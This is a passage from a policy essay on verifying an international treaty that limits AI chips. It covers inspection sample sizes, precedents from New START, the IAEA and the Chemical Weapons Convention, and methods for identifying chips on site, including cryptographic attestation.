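|---|---|---|---|---|
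| 2,000 | 19,000.5 | 0.001497 | 29 | 0.15% |
| 200 | 19,900.5 | 0.014867 | 296 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 19,990.5 | 0.139108 | 2,781 | 14% |
| 1 | 20,000 | 0.95 | 19,000 | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, inspectors need to check a random sample of about three times the total stock divided by the number of chips missing to have a 95% chance of detecting a theft. Large thefts therefore take few checks to detect, and a theft one-tenth the size takes about ten times as many.

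The IAEA's approximate sample size calculation is good enough for planning. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, it never gives a sample more than three items larger than the exact one in cases that matter for nuclear safeguards. However, Wendelberger (2022), in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, warns that approximations used in audits of nuclear material can give samples that are too small as well as too large. A treaty could require the exact calculation, which any laptop can do.

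Choosing D is harder, and depends on how many missing chips would matter. Seventeen H100s is just over the threshold in MIRI's draft. To detect the loss of that many from this site, the inspectorate would have to check about 3,230 chips, nearly a sixth of the total. It could check far fewer if the treaty were aimed at runs that need 10,000 chips.

Each check also takes time and stops some machines. Baker's rough cost estimate assumes that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day. At that rate, this site would lose 0.4% of its chip-days to 296 checks a year and 3.8% to 2,781 checks, and an operator would notice the larger loss. Shavit estimates that an inspector could examine at least 1,000 chips a year, checking each one's training records and looking for signs of tampering. At 1,000 a year, 2,781 checks would take one person nearly three years, though reading serial numbers alone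 should be faster.

### Why the draw must be random

The calculation holds only if every line has the same chance of selection and the host can't predict the choice. If the host knew which 296 chips the inspectors would ask for, it could keep those and ship out the other 19,704. The host could also predict the choice if inspectors always started with the nearest hall, or influence it if they let a site manager suggest a row of racks.

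The host has to fix its list before the draw, for example with a cryptographic commitment. Otherwise it could see which chips were selected and mark them as "in transit." No chips can move during the visit, and Baker proposes posting inspectors at the exits of rooms and buildings so that staff can't carry chips from a hall still awaiting inspection to one already checked. Baker also proposes making sites keep each chip for a minimum period after it arrives, so that a storage site can't always claim it sent the requested chips away the day before.

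A host with many sites could take a few chips from each. The IAEA manual covers a similar problem at a fuel plant that keeps uranium in seven categories of container. Inspectors sample each category as heavily as if all the missing material had come from it. If the diverter spreads the theft across categories, the chance of detection within each one falls, but the chance of escaping detection altogether is still about 5%.

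For the same reason, checking one national ledger takes far fewer checks than checking a separate ledger for each site. Suppose a country has 100 sites like this one, with 2 million chips in total, and its government removes 20 chips from each site, or 2,000 in all. To have a 95% chance of detecting the removal at any given site, inspectors would need 2,781 checks there, or 278,100 across the country. To have the same chance of detecting that 2,000 chips are missing nationwide, they need to check only 2,992 lines drawn from the whole ledger, about 30 per site. A typical visit then has only about a 3% chance of finding a missing chip, but the chance that all 100 visits find none is about 5%. Inspectors need to be able to visit all 100 sites, because the government would take chips from any site it knew was exempt.

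For the whole world, Baker assumed a stock of 2.5 billion chips. Finding a violation with 90% probability would then take 58,000 examinations a year if the violation needed 100,000 chips, and 580,000 if it needed 10,000. Baker estimates that the IAEA examines around 140,000 items a year in physical inventories, plus some 25,000 seals. With Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million frontier chips, Baker's formula gives only about 4,650 examinations a year for a violation that needs 10,000 chips. That is a small number for such an important treaty, though it covers only chips on the ledger.

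If a host refuses to let inspectors into its data centres, Shavit suggests taking the selected chips to a neutral site, with any sensitive storage removed first. Avellar and Grunewald suggest something similar for American export controls, giving owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send chips with particular serial numbers to an American embassy or consulate. They expect this to add only a small fraction to the hardware swaps that data centres already make, since about 0.45% of chips need replacing each year. That is true only of small samples. At the site with 20,000 chips, ordinary replacement would come to about 90 chips a year, and 296 return requests would be more than three times as many. The method also gives weaker evidence than a visit, because a chip that arrives within 48 hours was probably in the region but could have come from a hidden building across town.

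### Eight chips to a server

In practice the 20,000 chips would be in 2,500 servers of eight, though the calculation so far has assumed that inspectors check each chip separately. Most of the work in a check is stopping and opening a server, so inspectors who have opened one may as well read all eight serial numbers. The number of servers they need to open depends on how the host removed its chips.

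| Missing chips | Chips to check if drawn singly | Servers to open if whole servers are gone | Servers to open if each missing chip came from a different server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 29 | 29 | 2 |
| 200 | 296 | 281 | 36 |
| 20 | 2,781 | 1,579 | 347 |

If inspectors sample whole servers, N is 2,500 and D is the number of servers affected: 250, 25 and, for 20 chips, at least three. The host does better to remove whole servers than single chips. If it removes 200 chips as 25 whole servers, inspectors must select 281 servers to be 95% sure of finding one of the missing ones, compared with 36 if it takes one chip from each of 200 servers. Whole servers are also easier to resell and put back to work. Inspectors should therefore plan for the larger sample.

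An inspector would make a serious mistake by taking the sample size of 296 from the single-chip column and reading eight serial numbers in each of 37 servers. The chips in a server tend to be present or absent together, so checking eight of them reveals little more about missing servers than checking one. If 25 whole servers were gone, a sample of 37 would have only about a 31% chance of including at least one of them.

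Anyone who walked the aisles with a rack plan would see 25 empty server slots, and counting 2,500 servers takes about a day. To hide the removal of whole servers, a host would need to put something in their place.

### Innocent discrepancies

Repairs alone will make some ledger entries wrong, so a wrong entry is not yet evidence of cheating. Each replacement leaves the total unchanged, but until someone updates the ledger, it still lists the old chip as "installed" when a chip with another number is in its slot. The replacement rate of 0.45% comes from a study, cited by Avellar and Grunewald, of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States. That is about five chips a year at one academic centre, so the number at a busy commercial site could be quite different from the 90 a year estimated above.

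The damage depends on how quickly the host reports, so prompt reporting is more valuable here than a bigger sample. MIRI's draft lets governments go 90 days between updates. By the end of that period, about 22 unreported replacements would have built up at this site, and inspectors making 296 checks would have a 28% chance of finding at least one. With 2,781 checks, they would almost certainly find one. They would then spend their time investigating honest repairs, and the host would learn that mismatches rarely have consequences. If the host reported within a week, fewer than two replacements would be unreported on an average day, and the chance of a false alarm from 296 checks would be under 3%.

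Resale introduces different errors. Customers may buy from Nvidia, from a server builder such as Dell or Super Micro, or through a distributor and then one of many small resellers. At each transfer, someone may mistype a number, use the name of a parent company or forget to report. Avellar and Grunewald, who describe this network, judge that tracing every chip through it isn't feasible for export enforcement and suggest tracing a random sample. A treaty ledger has to cover every chip, because one unreported sale breaks the record for every later owner. The treaty could reduce the problem by allowing transfers only between registered sites, but this would be hard on small resellers.

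The usual problem with scrapping is that a technician throws away a dead board before anyone has certified it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that no one can repair them for use in an unmonitored facility. The payment gives owners a reason to keep their scrap. Baker mentions the option of storing old chips until they are obsolete, which would make a false claim of destruction less useful. But the stored chips would stay on the ledger, and inspectors would have to keep checking them.

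The hard part is telling a true explanation for a missing chip from an excuse. One sensible rule would be to accept an explanation only if a record from before the draw supports it, such as a repair ticket, a courier's receipt or a notice from the other site. The pattern of errors may also help, because careless record-keeping should produce surplus chips as well as missing ones. If someone moves a chip and forgets to record it, the chip is missing from one site and extra at another. A site where all the errors are missing chips therefore deserves a closer look.

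### Checks that pass a false chip

The sampling rule assumes that an inspector who looks at a false chip will recognise it. Veterinary inspectors have the same difficulty with imperfect tests for disease, and APHIS's *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, from the animal-health service of the US Department of Agriculture, gives a formula that allows for it. If δ is the chance that a check exposes a bad item, the rule becomes:

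n ≈ (N − (δD − 1)/2) × (1 − β^(1/D)) / δ

With 200 false chips at the example site, inspectors who recognise four fakes in five would need 371 checks instead of 296. If they recognised only half, they would need 594.

That is a modest burden, but the formula treats each check as a separate chance to notice something wrong. While livestock tests may fail more or less independently, a single government's forgeries would probably all pass or all be caught, because a workshop that can make one convincing dummy can make 200 of the same design. If inspectors can't recognise one of them, checking more won't help.

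Avellar and Grunewald describe an American criminal case that suggests how this might look. In a 2026 indictment, prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment already shipped. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. An inspector who checked every sticker in the building against a ledger might have found nothing missing.

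## What nuclear and chemical weapons inspections show

Governments have let outside inspectors check their lists of dangerous items for more than fifty years. The longest records come from the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, the IAEA's inspections of civilian nuclear plants, and the Chemical Weapons Convention. None of these gave inspectors a way to disable a missile, a reactor or a chemical plant, so their history is the best evidence of how well accounting works without a remote switch. However, chips differ from warheads and uranium in ways that weaken the comparison.

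### How New START tracked missiles

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) was in force between the United States and Russia from 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026. It is the closest precedent for a chip ledger because it tracked individual numbered objects. Each country could have up to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those out of service.

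Every missile and bomber had a serial number, or "unique identifier". Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the owner applied the identifier with its own technology and chose its size, but could never change the number. If a missile travelled in a launch canister, the owner marked the missile's first stage and repeated the number on the canister. A deployed missile's number also had to appear on or near its launcher, so inspectors could read it without anyone removing the missile.

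Both countries entered these numbers in a database, with the location of each item. They updated it whenever they moved forces between declared facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. Twice a year they exchanged new totals, including the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. In between, they notified each other of changes in location or deployment, such as when a heavy bomber spent more than 24 hours outside its home country, an example the Arms Control Association gave in 2011. The database's main entries were thus identity, status and site, as in a chip ledger.

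Each country could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" inspections, at bases with weapons in service. The other eight were "Type Two" inspections, at places such as storage depots and repair shops, where all the weapons were out of service.

For a Type One inspection, the team flew to an agreed airport and, within four hours of landing, named the base it wanted to see. Restrictions on movement then took effect at the base so that the host couldn't drive a missile away. The host told the inspectors how many warheads were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads by eye. They also read the identifiers of that missile and all the non-deployed missiles at the site, from a spot an escort picked.

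The order of these steps mattered because the host had to give a figure for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would choose. The host of a chip ledger would likewise have to fix its list before the random draw. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, but each warhead needed its own cover so that the inspectors could still count them. This is a very simple form of managed access, and the two countries used it routinely for nine years on some of their most secret objects.

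The procedure for identifiers would satisfy even the strict reading of the design rule, since inspectors only had to look at a number. But the owner made the marks, so it could have put the same number on two missiles, and inspectors would have noticed only if they came across both. A duplicate missile would have been hard to hide because missiles are large, few plants make them, and satellites watch the bases. A chip with a copied number would be easier to hide because it could be kept in any office building.

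Inspectors also checked few warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*, Russia had 526 deployed missiles and bombers in March 2022, and the Americans could count the warheads on at most ten missiles a year. If Russia had put extra warheads on 50 out of 500 missiles, inspecting ten at random would have had about a 65% chance of including at least one of the 50. With only five overloaded missiles, the chance would have been about 10%. The real odds would have depended on which bases had the extra warheads, because inspectors chose a base before they chose a missile. Still, the quota could deter large-scale cheating, but it was unlikely to catch a few extra warheads in a single year.

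### Nine years of inspections, then none

The two governments used the system heavily. Each made all 18 of its permitted inspections in 2011, according to *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, a 2012 US State Department fact sheet. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reports that they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications by 2020. The combined quota for nine full treaty years was 324, so they must have used nearly all the inspections they were allowed.

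They did this while relations were bad. In March 2014, during the crisis over Crimea, an unnamed source in the Russian Defence Ministry said Russia would stop admitting inspectors, according to *New START Treaty*, a chronology by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The totals show that inspections continued.

In 2020 the two countries agreed to suspend inspections because of COVID-19, but they continued to exchange data and notifications. When the United States tried to restart inspections in 2022, Russia closed its sites to inspectors. Russia said Western sanctions had kept out its inspectors' aircraft, caused visa problems in transit and made it difficult to pay for services, according to *FACTBOX* from TASS, the Russian state news agency. It argued that in practice only the Americans could inspect. The two sides arranged to discuss the problem in Cairo that November,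 but Russia postponed the meeting the day before it was due to start.

On 28 February 2023 Russia formally suspended its participation in New START and stopped sending data and notifications. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, President Putin said Russia would resume only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine, and if France and the United Kingdom joined arms control talks. Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty's numerical limits, but Putin's conditions had little to do with missile counts. The United States began withholding its own data in March and its notifications in June, and it also stopped facilitating Russian inspections.

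Washington called the suspension legally invalid but could not make Russia admit inspectors. The record from 2022 to 2024 gives some idea of what inspections and data exchanges had each contributed. For 2022, Russia was still supplying data, but the State Department couldn't confirm that it was within the warhead limit because nobody could check the figures on site. By 2024 there were neither inspections nor data, so the United States had to rely on satellites and other intelligence. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expresses "high confidence" that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the limits that year. However, Russia was probably close to the warhead limit and may have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year.

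According to the same report, inspections and data would have narrowed the uncertainty but not removed it. The fear of being caught might also have discouraged a false declaration. The lost precision matters more the closer a country is to its limit. If Russia had been 500 warheads below the limit, a small error in the American estimate would have made no difference. A chip treaty could leave a similar margin by setting its limits well below the level its parties consider dangerous.

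New START also left stored warheads out of its count and limited only those on deployed missiles, though each side could load stored warheads later. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) estimates that the two deployed arsenals could nearly double if both countries loaded as many as possible. The negotiators counted what they could check and accepted that risk. A chip treaty that exempted small clusters would accept a similar risk, but its parties would know less about the exempt chips, because anyone could own them.

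### Accounts, seals and cameras at nuclear plants

Counting is harder for the IAEA than it was under New START, because much of the material the agency tracks is powder, liquid or gas. Under its standard agreement with countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, which dates from the early 1970s, the agency aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of material in time for other governments to respond. For plutonium, that is 8 kilograms, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb.

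To find such a loss, the IAEA and the host divide each plant into material balance areas. The operator must be able to measure everything that enters or leaves an area and take stock of what is inside. The balance for each area then works like the one for a data centre, and a shortage can be traced to a single area of the plant. A data centre could cheaply do the same by treating the storeroom, the repair bench and each server hall as separate areas.

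Nuclear fuel for ordinary power reactors is a closer parallel to chips. It comes in sealed assemblies, each with its own number, so inspectors can count and identify them without weighing the uranium inside. While the reactor runs, inspectors can't see the assemblies in it, so they rely on seals over the core and cameras over the pool where used fuel cools. When the operator opens the reactor to refuel, the inspectors return and count again.

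The IAEA's traditional metal seal is a cap about the size of a coin that closes over the ends of a wire. Before issuing it, technicians photograph the unique pattern of marks inside the cap. An inspector later cuts the wire and sends the cap to Vienna, where technicians compare the marks with the photograph. A forger would have to copy marks that he can't see without breaking the seal. The seal's weakness is that inspectors may not discover a break or substitution until they collect it. Newer electronic seals record the time of each opening, and inspectors can read them on site.

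Cameras in tamper-indicating housings take pictures often enough that nobody should be able to remove a heavy cask of fuel between two frames. Some store the pictures until the inspectors' next visit, while others send them to the IAEA if the host agrees. Storing the pictures would easily fit the design rule. Cameras monitoring chips might need to take pictures more often, because a technician can carry off a server tray far faster than a crane can lift a fuel cask.

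Seals and cameras preserve what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge. If a container has stayed sealed since the last count, inspectors don't need to count its contents again. When continuity is lost, they have to start over, and sometimes they can't. In 2022 Iran removed IAEA cameras from sites including workshops that made parts for uranium centrifuges. The IAEA later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges Iran had made. Inspectors could still count the machines at declared plants, but they couldn't use that count to find out whether others had gone elsewhere. A gap in the monitoring of chip factories would cause the same difficulty, even if inspectors could later recount the chips in every data centre.

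### What Iraq left out and what South Africa had to prove

Iraq's nuclear declaration is the standard example of one that was correct but badly incomplete. Iraq had joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the enriched fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied and found all of it there, including at an inspection in November 1990.

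After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers in Iraq. Intelligence from governments and a defector helped inspectors find a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. One enrichment method used huge electromagnets at sites Iraq had never declared. Some of the research had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had not been entitled to enter. At one military site in June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away.

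The record of Iraq's declared fuel was accurate but almost irrelevant to the danger, and better sampling at Tuwaitha would only have confirmed it. Iraq also shows the limits of periodic visits to declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract weapons material from the inspected fuel, hoping to finish before the inspectors could respond. The bombing in January 1991 ended that plan.

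The IAEA's legal mandate had always covered all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, but its inspectors had concentrated on what governments declared. In 1997 the agency adopted a model Additional Protocol, under which countries also declare uranium mines, research and the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors may also visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. Countries have to accept the protocol separately, and some have refused or later stopped applying it.

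South Africa, by contrast, was trying to convince inspectors that it had nothing left to hide. It joined the non-proliferation treaty in July 1991 and sent the IAEA its initial inventory in October. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that the country had built six nuclear weapons and later dismantled them. The IAEA therefore had to decide whether the inventory included all the highly enriched uranium South Africa had ever made.

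Inspectors couldn't settle this by counting the stock, so they went back through years of operating records from the plant that had enriched the uranium. They calculated how much weapons-grade material it could have produced and compared the result with the declaration. The figures did not match at first, and agreed only after inspectors studied the plant's waste uranium more closely. In September 1993, about two years after receiving the inventory, the IAEA reported that it had found no sign that anything was missing.

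That result is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually good. There was one relevant plant, its logs survived, and the government let inspectors go nearly anywhere they had a reason to go. A chip treaty would begin with a similar reconstruction of the past in every country at once. Factory records might make this partly easier, since chips can be counted individually and a manufacturer knows how many it sold. But uranium enrichment leaves waste and traces at the site, whereas a hall that once housed accelerators may contain only empty racks and a large power supply.

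### Covered screens in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the most useful precedent for inspecting private companies. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), verified the destruction of all chemical weapons governments had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes of toxic agent. The last of it was destroyed in the United States in July 2023. The OPCW also inspects commercial plants that make or use chemicals with both peaceful and military applications. Governments must pass laws that bind their companies, declare plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts, and help inspectors gain access.

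Chemical companies worry about the same kind of exposure as AI companies. A process recipe can be worth a great deal, and a military site may have secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The convention's rules for managed access therefore list specific protective measures. The host may:

- remove sensitive papers
- cover displays and equipment
- log off computers and turn off instruments that show data
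- limit a chemical test to whether a listed substance is present
- let inspectors choose a set number of rooms at random, instead of entering all of them.

If the host keeps inspectors away from something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their question in another way.

Most of this would transfer to a data centre. The chemical test also suggests a good principle, that an instrument should report only what the treaty requires inspectors to check. But a covered screen also hides what a chip is computing. Managed access works well for a ledger because the inspector needs little information. It would be much harder to agree on what to cover if the inspector had to determine whether a training run was permitted.

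Any member of the convention that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member country, declared or not. The accused state can't refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a single objection on the treaty's council prevents the visit. The chemical weapons rule protects much better against a powerful violator.

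However, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host up to 108 hours after the inspectors land to let them into the site, compared with 24 hours after the council's call under MIRI's draft. During the wait, inspectors may monitor the exits and log the vehicles that leave. That would make it difficult to remove thousands of accelerators unnoticed, but an operator could still end a forbidden training run and delete the results within minutes.

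No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. The United States has repeatedly accused other members of violations in its annual reports without requesting one. The likely reasons are political. A government that makes a request may have to reveal how it got its information, an inspection that finds nothing would seem to clear the accused, and the accused can retaliate with a request of its own. The right to request inspections may have deterred some violations without being used, but nobody can measure that.

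Syria makes the deterrence argument harder to accept. It joined the convention in 2013, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material and gave it up for destruction. OPCW staff then found gaps in the declaration year after year. International investigators concluded that Syrian government forces used sarin, a nerve agent, in an attack in April 2017. Even then, no government requested a challenge inspection. For a chip treaty, I would rely little on a right that takes political courage to use, and more on routine visits that imply no accusation. Requiring a minimum number of short-notice inspections each year, at sites chosen by lot from those declared or suspected, might make such inspections routine before a crisis.

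### Where the comparison with chips fails

| | New START | IAEA safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | Chip ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Missiles, launchers, bombers and warheads | Nuclear material by weight, fuel assemblies by number | Chemicals by weight, munitions by number | Chips by number |
| Usual owner | Armed forces | Power companies and state laboratories | States for weapons, companies for industrial chemicals | Mostly companies |
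| Useful life | Decades | Decades or longer | Months to decades | A few years |
| Ordinary resale | No | Limited and licensed | Common for industrial chemicals | Common |
| What satellites can see | Launchers and bombers | Large plants | Some large plants | Large data centres, but not the chips |

New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,600 launchers and bombers between them, while Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips, more than 12,000 times as many. In the treaty's first nine years, the two countries sent about 2,200 notifications a year, or roughly 1.4 for every launcher and bomber allowed. At the same rate, the chip ledger would receive about 28 million notices a year, or some 75,000 a day. Officials couldn't read that many individually, although they could read every New START notification. But a parcel company processes far more records than that,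 and one notice could cover a whole shipment of servers.

The problem of keeping records can therefore be solved, and random sampling makes checking them manageable. A more serious problem is that satellites can't provide a second count of chips. When Russia stopped reporting, the United States could still watch silos, submarines and airfields. If a host stopped reporting its chips, satellites would show that a data centre was still standing and perhaps still giving off heat, but nobody outside would know whether it had 20,000 accelerators or 30,000.

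Chips also change hands and wear out much faster than missiles. The United States first deployed the Minuteman III missile in 1970 and still relies on it. If an accelerator is useful for five years, about a fifth of the world's stock has to be replaced every year to keep the total constant. At Epoch's figure, that means about 4 million chips arriving and 4 million leaving each year. Each arrival and departure has to be recorded, and any record could contain an honest mistake or a false claim of destruction. Missile removals were rare. In 2024 the United States eliminated six Minuteman IIIs and the first stages of eight submarine-launched missiles.

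AI chips also differ from nuclear weapons in who owns them. Two defence ministries ran nearly everything that New START covered, and each could order its own staff to admit inspectors. A chip treaty would have to reach cloud companies, universities, resellers and their customers, some of whom would object in court. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows, however, that governments can extend international inspections to private industry if they write the duty into national law. They can also reserve a right to refuse, as the United States did in its implementing law, which lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

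Several practices seem to apply to chips despite all these differences. The host should commit to its declaration before inspectors choose what to check, and notices should cover changes between visits. Inspectors should have a narrow question they can answer while the host keeps its secrets covered. None of this depends on how many items there are or who owns them. Outsiders' confidence that a missile count was complete does not carry over to chips, because it came from the size of the missiles rather than the paperwork.

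### When a host withdraws consent

Each of these regimes depended on the host state continuing to admit inspectors. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the non-proliferation treaty the following month. Iran removed cameras in 2022 and Russia suspended New START in 2023. These breaks were less complete, but in each case the inspectors could only report what monitoring they had lost.

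New START then expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension, and Russian officials said six days later that they would observe the old limits for as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Such a promise involves no inspections or exchange of data. Half a year later the two countries were still not discussing a replacement, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported. In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

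The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will be allowed around each other's territory any time soon. It suggests that governments could instead cooperate to make their launchers and bombers visible to satellites. Satellites would be of little use for checking chips indoors, so a ledger that depends on visits is more easily disrupted by bad relations than a missile treaty is. However, the OPCW's international staff inspect chemical plants in all three countries. Multinational inspectors at commercial data centres may be easier to accept than American officers at a Chinese missile base, and a dispute over one country's visas or flights would be less likely to stop their visits.

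Negotiators could also split cooperation across several agreements. After the suspension of New START, the U.S. State Department (2023) said it was still notifying Russia of missile launches because a separate 1988 agreement required it. If separate agreements covered factory reports, transfer notices and site inspections, a government's withdrawal from one would not automatically end the others.

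When inspectors can't enter or an update doesn't arrive, the other parties at least know the date on which their information stopped being reliable. Missiles take years to build and deploy, so information about them went out of date slowly, and American analysts could still say something useful about Russia's forces in 2024. The last verified count of a country's chips would go out of date much faster, because a prohibited training run could take only weeks.

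## Identifying a chip on the spot

When a host admits inspectors, their count is only as reliable as their ability to spot fakes, such as the labelled replicas alleged in the Super Micro case. Inspectors have to establish that the accelerator in the rack is the one listed in the ledger. Under the design rule, they must do this on site without any link to the outside.

Testing the chip offline also prevents a simple fraud. A host could move a real accelerator to a hidden building and leave a networked dummy in its slot, which could pass the inspector's questions to the real chip and return the answers. Inspectors would need to unplug every network cable before the test, and perhaps move the server into a shielded room in case it contained a hidden radio.

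### Serial numbers

An inspector can read a serial number printed on the casing or query the server's software for one stored in the chip, then look it up in the ledger. Either reading takes seconds. A host can forge a printed number with little more than a label printer, or a stored one by changing the software that reports it. Tests of reading accuracy don't measure this risk, because a copied number matches the ledger perfectly.

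Scher and Thiergart rate verifying chip identity as highly feasible within one to three years, but they don't consider plain serial numbers robust against an adversary. The numbers still help with finding the right ledger line and noticing unrecorded repairs.

### A key inside the chip

A signing key is much harder to copy. The chip holds a secret number, the private key, and anyone may know the matching public key. An inspector sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip combines it with the private key to compute a signature, and the inspector uses the public key to check it. An old signature fails this check because it was computed from a different random number.

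If the key stays secret, the chance of guessing a valid signature is negligible. But a host might copy the key from a real chip into a dummy. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia did not design its attestation system to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken some attestation systems. A host has the same access for years and can practise on spare chips. A valid signature therefore shows that the key is present but is weaker evidence that the real chip is present.

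Copying keys would still be laborious if each chip had its own. To hide 200 accelerators and use them elsewhere, a host would have to extract 200 keys without ruining the chips. But an easy, repeatable extraction method would remove that obstacle, and the signatures would still pass verification.

Inspectors could take some chips apart to look for tampering. Ansari cites an auditing framework whose strictest level includes destructive tests of hardware samples. At about $31,000 per H100, dismantling five chips would cost roughly $156,000. If 200 of 20,000 chips were dummies, a sample of five would have only a 5% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% would require dismantling 296 chips, which would cost more than $9 million.

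A timed calculation would be cheaper to add. The inspector could ask all eight accelerators in a server to multiply large tables generated from the random number. An H100 needs at least 100 seconds for 10^17 operations, while a card a tenth as fast needs more than 16 minutes. Checking the product takes far less computing than producing it. To pass, a dummy would have to contain an accelerator about as fast as the missing one, so the host would gain little by hiding the original.

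### One inspection, step by step

Suppose inspectors visit the data centre with 20,000 covered chips, and the host has already committed to its list. One check could go like this:

1. The host and the inspectors each write down a number from 1 to 20,000 and seal it in an envelope. They open the envelopes and find 15,221 and 19,086, which add up to 34,307. They subtract 20,000 and get 14,307. Neither side could steer the result without knowing the other's number.
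2. Line 14,307 of the ledger lists an H100 with the status "installed", in the third position of server 1,789. The host's staff stop the server's work, clear its memory and unplug the network. The inspector reads the label and counts the accelerators.
3. The inspector connects a reader to the server with a short cable and sends a random number 256 bits long.
4. The chip signs that number together with short codes that identify its software. It returns the signed report and a certificate for its key.
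5. Both sides check the signature against the public key on line 14,307, and confirm that the random number in the report is the one the inspector sent.
6. They compare the site, server and status with the ledger, then both sign the result.

A valid signature from a key on another line suggests a technician swapped two chips. Without a valid signature, the chip may be broken or a dummy, and the inspector can seal the server until the host explains. The inspector would then send a different random number to each of the other seven chips in the server.

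The middle steps resemble Nvidia's existing procedure, as a developer outlined it in a post on the company's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* In that outline, the request goes through the driver, the software that operates the chip. The host controls the driver and could send the request to the wrong chip, but it could not alter the signed report without invalidating the signature.

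The usual procedure also relies on an internet connection. One of the results listed in Nvidia's *GPU Claims* is whether a certificate has been revoked, which the verifier checks by contacting a server. Intel's attestation service sends evidence from Nvidia chips to Nvidia's online verifier and issues no confirmation if that verifier is unavailable.

An inspectorate could avoid this by recording each chip's public key when the chip leaves the factory. Inspectors would carry the list of keys, along with a dated list of keys known to be compromised. They would have to update the second list before each visit, and a key stolen since the last update would still pass.

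### Who owns the reader

If the host supplies the reader, it might report a match for a dummy chip. If the inspectorate supplies it, the host may fear that the reader will copy data, plant software or report a false mismatch to support an accusation.

With signatures, neither side has to trust the reader much. The reader only passes a random number to the chip and a report back, and the host and the inspectors can copy that report to their own computers and check the signature separately. A reader that has been tampered with can't forge a valid signature. It could corrupt a good one, but a second attempt with the other side's reader would expose that.

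The device that reads a chip's identity can be simple, with a published design and no radio. The inspectorate could bring several identical readers, let the host choose which to use and which to dismantle beforehand, and leave them all behind after the visit. When Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", they are referring to clusters that could rerun parts of another country's AI work, not to a device this simple.

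The signed reports could carry secrets out of the building. Some signature methods include a random part in which a compromised chip could hide data. At 32 bytes per signature, 296 reports could carry about 9 kilobytes, which is far too little for a model's weights but enough for passwords or encryption keys. A signature method without a random part would prevent this, or the inspectors could keep the raw reports in a sealed box at the site and take home only a list of results.

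### Why the maker matters

A signature is evidence of a real accelerator only if someone trustworthy confirms that the key belongs to one, and at present the manufacturer does this. According to Nvidia's documentation, only the device can use its private key, and the company provides certificates that lead back to its own certificate authority. For one security component that stores such keys outside the main chip, Nvidia doesn't support attestation certificates from anyone else.

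A host would therefore be trusting a foreign company and the government that can give it orders. The manufacturer might keep copies of keys or certify devices that don't exist. It could also revoke a genuine chip's certificate. The chip would go on computing, but if the inspectorate relied on the manufacturer's certificates, the chip would fail inspection and the host would appear to be cheating. The power to revoke certificates is weaker than a remote switch, but it would give an outsider some of the same leverage.

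The inspectorate would have a similar problem with chips made in the host country. A government could order a domestic manufacturer to put the same key in two chips, send one to a declared site and hide the other.

Certificates from other parties could reduce dependence on the manufacturer. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, describes an arrangement in which the manufacturer vouches for a device's key and a separate party can then issue its own certificate for the key. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the company's ConnectX-9 network card has room for certificates from customers. The card shows that Nvidia can build the feature, though it isn't an accelerator.

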